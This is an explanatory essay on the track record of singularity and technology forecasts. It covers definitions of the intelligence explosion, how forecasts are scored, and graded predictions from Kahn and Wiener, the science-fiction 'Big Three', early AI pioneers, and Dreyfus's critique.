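# Predictions of transformative technology and the singularity: their track record and the quality of the debate

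## What the singularity means and how a forecast is graded

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that people living before it cannot foresee life after it. Most writers who use the term today mean one caused by an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence as each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) designs a better one. This would produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Versions of the idea have circulated since the 1950s, often with predicted dates. Some of those dates have passed, so readers can check the predictions if it is clear what each author meant by "singularity" and what would count as being right.

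### Three senses of the word

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, about ever faster progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Neither man tied the idea to superhuman minds, but the British statistician I. J. Good did. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far outperform any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can.

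In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than itself. This is because people were able to design the first machine, and it can improve on the best they can design. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and this continues as long as each machine does what it is capable of.

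Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His guess that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks much more accurate, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Good said the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good tend to leave out that condition. Good's longtime assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

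The name caught on through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who first used it in print in 1983. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He based his timing largely on the steady growth of computer hardware. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, the later of which has not yet passed: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

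Vinge argued that people could not foresee what would happen once minds much faster than ours existed. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, while humans test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran these tests faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and past that point "our models must be discarded". He also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines, and no machine would ever wake up. He thought this could happen if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude, rather than the three that optimists estimated.

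Chalmers traces a separate argument, about speed, to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose processors double in speed after every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite limit. Physical law rules out infinite speed but allows speeds far beyond the brain's. Chalmers reserves the strict sense of "singularity" for growth to infinite speed and takes Good's intelligence explosion, with or without the speed-up, as the core sense.

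In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the word's many meanings into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The accelerating-change school, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so change will be faster than the recent past suggests. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to tell fairly precisely when a technology will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything beyond that point, because predicting a smarter mind's choices would take a mind at least as smart.

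The third school is Good's. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Call that average *k*. One initial improvement then leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in total. If *k* is 0.5, the total is 2, and if *k* is 0.9, the total is 10. Above the threshold of 1, the total grows until it reaches a physical limit. Good's reasoning shows at most that a next step exists. It does not give a value for *k*, and later disputes about the speed of AI takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) are largely about that value.

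Yudkowsky observed that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong claims of both the event horizon and intelligence explosion schools. The schools also differ in how many checkable predictions they produce. Accelerating change produces many dated predictions. The strong form of the event horizon produces only one, the date when smarter-than-human AI arrives, and the intelligence explosion produces none without added assumptions about timing, such as Good's.

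### What makes a forecast gradable

Grading a forecast means deciding, by a stated rule, whether it came true. This requires a date and an event defined clearly enough for strangers to agree on whether it happened. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old predictions for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and found some that meet this standard and some that don't. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check against measurements. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 gave no accuracy figure. Another 1964 forecast was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It came true in 1997 if beating people at chess counts, since IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion that year, but it did not come true if the phrase means broad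 competence.

A forecast also needs a probability. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time has done respectably if they gave each one a 50% chance, but poorly if they gave each one 90%. The usual measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

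A person who believes the chance is *q* but announces *p* should expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is lowest, and therefore best, when the person honestly announces *p* = *q*, so shading a forecast to look bold or safe worsens the score on average.

Probabilities also make it possible to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of everything a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% occurs. Calibration is only part of accuracy, as an invented example shows. Take ten countries, two of which will change their borders within a decade:

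- Ann says "no change" for all ten, at 0%. Her average score is 0.20.
- Ben somehow knows that two in ten will change, and gives every country 20%. He averages 0.16.
- Carla gives 70% to the two that do change and 10% to each of the others. She averages 0.026.

Ben is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't identify which countries to worry about. Carla is slightly underconfident, but her forecasts are far more useful. Ann's and Ben's scores are baselines that a forecaster could match without studying any single country. A forecaster who cannot beat them has shown no skill, however many predictions come true. Muehlhauser's example of an easy prediction is that world population will exceed five billion in ten years.

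Ben used the simplest version of the outside view, which is forecasting from how often similar things have happened before. Carla, if she wasn't just lucky, used the inside view, looking at the particular causes in each country. Neither method is enough by itself for most questions, and common advice is to start from the past rate and adjust it.

Measuring calibration also requires many forecasts. If someone predicts the singularity only once, with 70% confidence, the outcome will be very weak evidence of whether 70% was a reasonable number.

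### Why distant forecasts are hard

A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who forecasts the state of AI in thirty years won't learn the result in time to improve, and may never learn it. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who produced or funded even the most prominent long-range studies had ever gone back to check the forecasts. With no check planned, forecasters had little reason to try hard for accuracy.

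The outside view also has few past cases to draw on. Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of human life on Earth, which happened only once. Other forecasters could start from the industrial revolution or from the many failed AI predictions, and each choice gives a different base rate.

Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to grade. A 1964 forecast was that a central data store "with wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser notes, networked computing grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. "Human-level AI" is vague in the same way. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if the agency that measured the quantity stops measuring it.

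People also tend to underestimate how fast small risks accumulate over long horizons. If an event has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, independent of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is about 63%, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634.

Finally, the forecasts people remember are a poor sample of the forecasts people made. Muehlhauser found most of the debate over long-range forecasting to be anecdotal, with believers listing prescient predictions and doubters listing failed ones. A commenter on an earlier forum post, *Futurism's Track Record*, warned of the same problem and urged anyone studying past predictions to choose them systematically. A fair test starts from a complete list drawn up before anyone knew the results.

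### What is known about accuracy over decades

Muehlhauser looked for such tests of forecasts of ten years or more. He found a few retrospective studies and commissioned another, but concluded that he could learn little of value from any of them. The problems included vague wording, missing probabilities and missing baselines, and the studies could rarely show why one method had done better than another. He found no study of a large and varied set of long-range forecasts that avoided these problems, so his review leaves open whether such forecasting works.

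In 2023 he added a reference to new results from the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had collected probability forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) graded these forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to openly declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a verifiable test. The 1997 group also assessed 40 possible secessions and border changes. The study counted participants as experts if the subject was central to their professional work, and the others were well-educated generalists.

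Tetlock and colleagues compared these people with Ann's and Ben's methods. Ben's method had an unfair advantage because it used the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. The last four columns give average Brier scores.

| Question and horizon | Share that changed | Always "no change" | Actual rate for every case | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
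| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The experts did well at forecasting which countries would declare nuclear weapons. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that later declared them and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% from the generalists. One forecaster's notes from 1997 show how well the inside view can work. The forecaster judged that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

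Experts had no edge in forecasting border changes, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with each year further ahead as they did for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that bomb-building rests on better-understood principles than the break-up of states does. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy in both fields, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead.

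This is evidence of foresight over 25 years, but the evidence is narrow. Three countries account for every "yes" on the nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they warn against sweeping conclusions. Those forecasters also had a list of plausible candidates and a history of similar events, which a forecaster of the first superintelligence lacks.

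A single event can determine which forecasters score better, which matters for any forecast of an unprecedented upheaval. In 1997, the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. None were used, so the experts scored better. If nuclear weapons had been used in combat by 2007, the experts' average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73, even though their reasoning would have been the same.

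For dangers of this kind, Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, −ln(*p*) when the event happens, because the Brier score barely separates a small probability from a tiny one. If a catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.81, and one who gave it 1% gets 0.98. Their logarithmic penalties are 2.3 and 4.6.

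## Technology forecasts of the 1940s to 1960s, graded decades later

Several people have graded two large sets of mid-century technology forecasts whose target dates have passed. One is a list of a hundred innovations in *The Year 2000* (1967), by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. The other consists of predictions that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made in their non-fiction. In the fullest counts, a little under half of each set was correct. Graders disagree about those counts, and even more about whether that is a good result.

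### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces the list to a commission on the year 2000 that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up in October 1965. Its thirty members wanted a compilation of likely and possible developments as a starting point for their discussions, and they gave the job to Kahn, a fellow member. He and Wiener assembled the book from five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn had co-founded in 1961.

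The book lists technologies in three groups, from most to least likely. The first has 100 innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each one there was a responsible opinion that it would very probably arrive before 2000, and that they themselves "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". The second has 25 less likely innovations, and the third has ten radical ones that they did not expect by 2000 and that might never arrive.

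Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts independently rate each item on the first list from 1 (a truly remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that came true, and a 3 meant something that might still happen. About 45% of the items averaged 2 or lower and were counted as accurate. This rule is fairly strict, because an item that five experts scored 2 and three scored 3 would average 2.4 and fail, even though most of the panel thought it had happened.

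The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, "pervasive business use of computers", satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers, and a wide range of uses for lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based missile defense. The experts agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasting, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

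The Finnish science journalist Kalevi Rantanen (2007) went through the same list and found that only about 20 of the innovations had happened by 2000. He put lasers among the other 80 because people used them less than Kahn and Wiener had predicted, whereas Albright's panel had put them in the top four. Rantanen also grouped unclear outcomes with failures and gave no rule for separating that group from the successes. Kahn and Wiener had missed some major innovations, above all the personal computer. Allowing for those, Rantanen estimated, crudely by his own admission, that about 10% of the future is predictable.

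Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with at most about 50% in any other field, including aerospace, health, materials and defense. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication technologies were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment and learn, and their work kept the trend going. He advises forecasters to look for such trends.

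In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) had noted the same split in an old copy of the Hudson Institute's forecasts. They were right about real-time banking, fax machines, personal pagers and "perhaps even two-way pocket phones", but wrong about personal flying platforms, interplanetary travel, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light cities.

Kay's explanation makes Albright's advice look harder to follow. According to Kay, the institute had extended historic trends in every field, and anyone who did that in 1966 for transport, materials or drugs would have expected far more than happened. So a forecaster looking for sustained trends would have found plenty, most of which were about to slow down. Even in electronics, where the trend continued, Kahn and Wiener expected people to use terminals connected to a giant central computer and did not foresee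 how small and cheap computers would become.

Some forecasts failed for reasons unrelated to engineering. Kay notes that automated grocery stores had become technically feasible, but people did not want them. This fits Muehlhauser's earlier impression, in *Futurism's Track Record*, that past futurists judged technical feasibility fairly well but were often too optimistic about dates and had little idea which products would sell.

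Kahn and Wiener's score of 45% should be judged partly by how confident they were. Muehlhauser infers their confidence from their second list, for which they considered even-money bets reasonable, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they thought every item on the first list was more likely than that, they gave each a probability above 83%, which fits their remark about agreeing with 90–95% of the estimates. Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser takes this to refer to the book's broad scenarios. He concludes that they were hugely overconfident about the hundred innovations.

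If the forecasters had given every item a 90% probability, with 45% correct, their average Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. In computers and communication alone, the same 90% would have scored a respectable 0.17.

It is still hard to say how much skill went into the list, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same hundred innovations were. The closest comparison is probably with two large Japanese technology forecasts that Rantanen cites. In the 1970–71 forecast, 26% of 588 topics came true, and in the 1976 forecast, 21% of 549 did. Kahn and Wiener's success rate is higher than these by Albright's count and about the same by Rantanen's, but the Japanese topics may have been harder.

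### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) in response to a common objection to his work. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against looking only at people famous for getting big things right.

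Karnofsky therefore wanted people who had thought about future technology but were famous for something else. He remembered that science fiction has a "Big Three", looked up who they were, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions they made outside their fiction. This avoids the most obvious selection problem, but some bias may remain because writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous were probably less likely to become classic authors.

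Arb had about eight weeks. It collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, which covered about a third of the three men's non-fiction. It searched these for predictions using pattern-matching and manual reading, and contractors then scored each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. It also offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of their corrections.

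The scorers rated difficulty from 1 to 5, according to how far a prediction departed from what people believed at the time:

- 1: already generally known
- 2: the expert consensus
- 3: speculative, but in line with existing trends
- 4: ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

Karnofsky's main results cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead. His accuracy figures leave out ambiguous items and near misses. The fifth column below counts them as wrong, which gives the lowest score that Arb's grades allow. "Hard" means a difficulty of 4 or 5. The last column covers hard predictions that were purely about what technology could do and had a definite date.

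| Author | Right / wrong / ambiguous | Total | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, counting ambiguous as wrong | Hard | Hard, technical and dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 66 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 325 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 67 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 | 0 of 1 |

Clarke made about 70% of these predictions, so any combined figure mostly reflects his record. The strictest column has only 18 predictions, too few to rank the authors.

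Karnofsky found Asimov the most impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars", with a crewed expedition in the works. He also predicted that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. His other 1964 predictions included vehicles that traveled a foot or two above the ground and life-size 3-D television in slowly turning transparent cubes.

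Clarke was about as accurate, but many of his correct predictions were that progress would be unexciting. For example, he predicted that the first probes to other planets would orbit without landing. His misses include factories that would use fusion power to extract metals from seawater. Heinlein made many outlandish predictions about space travel, and some of his correct predictions were that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen.

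The difficulty ratings are probably the weakest part of the data, because the scorers had to imagine how a claim sounded decades ago while knowing how it turned out. Gavin Leech, who worked on the project, says he often smirked at a claim and then realized that it had come true under a different name. Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. Arb later lowered that prediction's difficulty to 3, which took it out of the strictest group, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change. If predictions seem easier once they have come true, the hit rate for hard predictions will look lower than it should.

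Overall, Karnofsky judges the three "mediocre" but far from clueless, and thinks they did about as well as one would expect from reasonably thoughtful people who didn't try very hard. He admits that there is no clear benchmark and that others could read the same examples differently. He takes a similar view of Kahn and Wiener. He thinks people often get 40–50% of interesting long-range predictions right, and that many of them look foolish only because they expressed too much confidence.

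### A stricter grader

Later in 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu published a review of futurists that reached a much harsher conclusion. He sampled Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, most of whom made their graded predictions after the 1960s. Only three made enough concrete predictions for a meaningful percentage score. The business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score or wrote mainly about dates that had not yet arrived.

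Luu graded predictions "as written". If a prediction joined two claims with "and", both had to come true, and near misses counted as misses. Luu did not count a statement that something "may" happen as a prediction, since no outcome could make it false. Arb was more lenient. It gave full marks to a passage saying that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the fullest, to a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sports, and to a prediction that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent. Luu would not have scored the pollution prediction because it only says that an existing trend will continue.

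The choice of grading rule can change a score substantially. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 (50%) for a set of predictions from 2004. Under the looser standard often applied to futurists, which gives credit for getting the general direction right, Luu would have given him between 7 and 8 (78% to 89%).

Lenient grading does not explain the whole gap. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score significantly higher than his futurists if near misses counted against them. He has further objections to many of the items that Arb marked right, but he did not regrade the full set. Longer time horizons don't explain the futurists' lower scores either, because the futurists were often looking less far ahead than the novelists. Dixon, for example, was writing in 1998 about 2005. A more likely reason is that the futurists predicted many large changes all arriving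 at once, while some of the novelists' correct predictions were quite modest.

Luu also looked for people who had done better, to see what they did differently. Two were Yegge and the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his resolved public bets. The third was Microsoft's leadership in the 1990s, whose internal memos came out in a court case. Luu could not score the memos because they gave no firm dates, but in them Microsoft's leaders foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system.

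Yegge and the Microsoft executives knew their subject in detail and constantly received information about it from inside large technology companies. They were also hard on their own mistakes. Yegge thought readers had scored him too generously, and Microsoft's executives criticized themselves for failing to see how much a lack of backward compatibility would hurt some of their products.

The weaker forecasters usually applied one or two big ideas to subjects they knew only superficially. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would keep getting cheaper, but he concluded that homes would have many lines by 2005. He did not think through how people would use phones once they had mobiles and digital connections. Albright's advice to look for steady trends would not have prevented this mistake.

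Caplan, by contrast, mostly waited for others to make extreme claims and then bet against them. This method would be of little use for predicting a technological upheaval because, as Luu points out, someone who uses it will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

Luu's advice about expertise is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. He acknowledges that he picked the successful forecasters from memory, so he may have remembered people who were lucky. He also gives the counterexample of Steve Ballmer, a later head of Microsoft, who had information as good as his predecessors' but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

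### Heinlein on space travel

In a 1949 article, Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this as wrong. A reader objected that it was a good prediction, since Heinlein made it eight years before the first satellite. If "space travel" means a human going into space, the prediction came true in 1961, 12 years after the article.

The person who collected the data replied that Heinlein meant space travel for large numbers of people. Just before the sentence in question, a couple discuss a relative who lives on the Moon because of her bad heart, and the husband tells his wife that she will go there too when she is old. The reader checked his own copy and agreed that the context pointed toward mass travel. On that reading, Heinlein was wrong.

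Arb and the reader did not agree about another line from the same article, which said that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, "C.O.D." (cash on delivery), and would be yours when you paid for it. Arb read this as a prediction of cheap tickets for ordinary customers. The reader thought Heinlein meant that any society willing to pay the enormous cost could have the technology, which is much harder to call wrong. In a third case, the reader's objection lowered Heinlein's score. Arb had given him credit for predicting that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and it agreed to change this to ambiguous, though the reader would have called it a complete miss.

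Changing the grade of the space travel remark would raise Heinlein's overall score only from 32% to 33%, but it would double his hits among hard predictions from one to two. More importantly, many predictions in both collections require the same choice between grading the literal sentence and grading the broader future the author described. A grader who consistently chooses the literal sentence will get a different overall result from one who consistently chooses the broader description.

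### From old forecasts to forecasts of AI

Karnofsky looked at past forecasts to learn what they might imply about AI. He argues that the three novelists were mostly guessing casually, without giving probabilities or weighing arguments. Recent forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, draw on surveys of hundreds of AI researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours. Many of the people behind them had also trained themselves to give calibrated probabilities. Karnofsky expects these forecasts to be better than the novelists', but he thinks his case holds even if they are only as good.

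Luu thinks Karnofsky rated the historical record too highly, and he doubts that the newer methods add much. One of the AI reports that Karnofsky relied on is hundreds of pages long, but Luu found that its result depended mostly on how much computing power a dollar would buy in the future. The model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI with no further improvement in hardware, and 88% with unlimited free computing. According to Luu, the estimate of future computing power per dollar came from someone who was not a deep expert in semiconductors or a related field. He argues that adding a probability to such a guess does not make it more reliable.

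The older of the two collections also gives some reason to doubt Karnofsky's assumption that more effort makes forecasts more accurate. Kahn and Wiener were professionals who drew on five years of an institute's research, and Albright judged that about 45% of their forecasts came true. Asimov and Clarke got 44% and 47% with what Karnofsky considers very little effort. The comparison is rough, because the graders used different rules and the professionals may have chosen harder questions.

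Karnofsky's weaker claim, that forecasts of AI deserve attention even if they are no better than the old ones, is easier to defend. Asimov got about half of his hard predictions right, and a 50% chance of transformative AI would obviously matter. At Heinlein's rate of 1 in 17, the chance would be about 6%, and whether that is enough depends on the stakes, which can't be determined from a track record. Neither rate probably applies anyway, because most of the graded predictions are about single inventions or modest social changes, and their success rate is weak evidence about the chance of something as unusual as an intelligence explosion.

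The collections are even weaker evidence of when AI might reach a given level. Kahn and Wiener used one deadline for everything, so an innovation that arrived in 1970 counted the same as one that arrived in 1999, and one that arrived in 2001 was late. Arb had to supply the dates for most of the novelists' predictions. A forecaster who was right about every technology but twenty years too early each time could do well or badly on either list, depending on the cutoff.

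## The first AI forecasts and Hubert Dreyfus's criticism

The founders of AI research expected rapid progress on language, mathematics and chess, and some of them set deadlines of ten years or less. Machines succeeded in all three, but decades late. In 1965, two years before the main deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI research was already stalling and that digital computers could never do much of what its leaders promised. He was right about the deadlines and the methods of the time, but wrong about what digital computers could do.

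### The Dartmouth proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for support for ten people to spend two months together the next summer. The project gave the field its name. It was based on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The organizers expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems by the end of the summer.

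*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls the proposal's predictions very wrong, because all the tasks turned out to be far harder than the proposal suggested and nobody had completed them by 2014. This is fair to say of the organizers' hopes, but they literally forecast only a significant advance on one problem. At the workshop, Marvin Minsky proposed some simple rules for proving theorems in geometry. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) reports that people followed the rules by hand and got an elegant proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Herbert Gelernter then built the rules into a program, which by 1958 was proving harder theorems. By a lenient standard, this could count as the advance the organizers forecast.

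Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that in 1955 the proposal would have seemed the most reliable forecast available. Some of the organizers had built computers or programming tools, so they knew from experience what machines could do. The organizers broke the problem into parts and suggested simple models for several of them. Computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody yet knew that understanding an ordinary sentence would be much harder.

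A critic could still have asked whether the early successes were just the easy ones. The IBM 701, which one of the organizers had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory (about 9 kilobytes). Anyone who expected such a machine to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. McCarthy and colleagues considered this but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write good enough programs. This was probably their biggest mistake, since today's leading systems needed far more computing power as well as new methods.

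### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a speech to operations researchers that he had prepared with his fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Their evidence was a handful of working programs, as the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show. One program found proofs in logic, one designed small electric motors, and one composed music that a "competent judge" had found interesting. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few", but made four predictions for the next ten years:

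- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1996, a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s. People can dispute how important that was, but AI systems have since proved much more important conjectures.
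- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. It is hard to date this one, because Simon didn't say which critics had to agree.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs. Many psychologists came to treat thinking as computation from the late 1970s, but it is doubtful that most theories ever fitted Simon's description.

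None of the four had clearly come true by November 1967. Simon noted that he was off by a factor of four on chess, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. A few months after Deep Blue's match against Kasparov, Crocker (1997) argued in an online discussion that the chess prediction was still unfulfilled, because IBM had tuned the machine to beat Kasparov and it would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for the championship. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player, so the objection now affects only the date on which the prediction came true.

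Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that the psychology prediction failed partly because psychologists rarely used computers. A co-founder of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies favored the new approach, but in 1965–66 debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours that the center's computer ran in an average week. The center was still not simulating thought in 1969. Attitudes changed once psychologists had personal computers in their laboratories.

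Simon and Newell also said that machines already existed "that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Nobody can grade that forecast, because it has no date. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use such words for machines without defining them. Simon and Newell replied that the words meant exactly what they mean when applied to people. Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth organizers made a similar mistake, and that describing simple models in human terms gave the organizers an illusion of understanding and hid how much work remained.

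### Why Dreyfus expected progress to stall

Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. RAND hired Dreyfus through Stuart to evaluate its AI program, which Newell and Simon led (Brey 2001). Dreyfus presented his evaluation in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

Dreyfus found the same pattern of quick success on easy versions of a task, then confident predictions, then very little progress across the field. In 1956, a chess program had beaten a beginner on a reduced, six-by-six board. Nine years later, Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played badly on a full board. A program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation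 in ten years. Programmers had quickly built mechanical dictionaries, but no program could reliably use context to choose the right meaning of a word.

Dreyfus thought people avoided these difficulties by using three abilities that programs lacked. He called one of them "fringe consciousness" and illustrated it with a chess player who had described his thoughts aloud. The player first noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves one by one. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player could not have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus argued that cues from the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the rook without his examining each cue individually.

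Another ability was distinguishing what is essential in a problem from what is not. A program by Newell, Shaw and Simon planned solutions to logic problems using only "essential" operations. But the programmers had decided beforehand which operations were essential, and Dreyfus thought this was the step that required insight.

People also tolerate ambiguity, and make a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher on machine translation. A child is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that "pen" means a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought that no imaginable program could work this out, and that giving a computer all the facts people know was a fantasy.

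AI researchers regarded such problems as temporary. Dreyfus traced their confidence to what he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps like those of a computer program. If so, programmers only have to find the steps. Newell and Simon had compared one of their programs with a person solving the same problem and found five discrepancies. Dreyfus complained that they treated the discrepancies as gaps to fill later, when these could have been evidence that the person was thinking differently.

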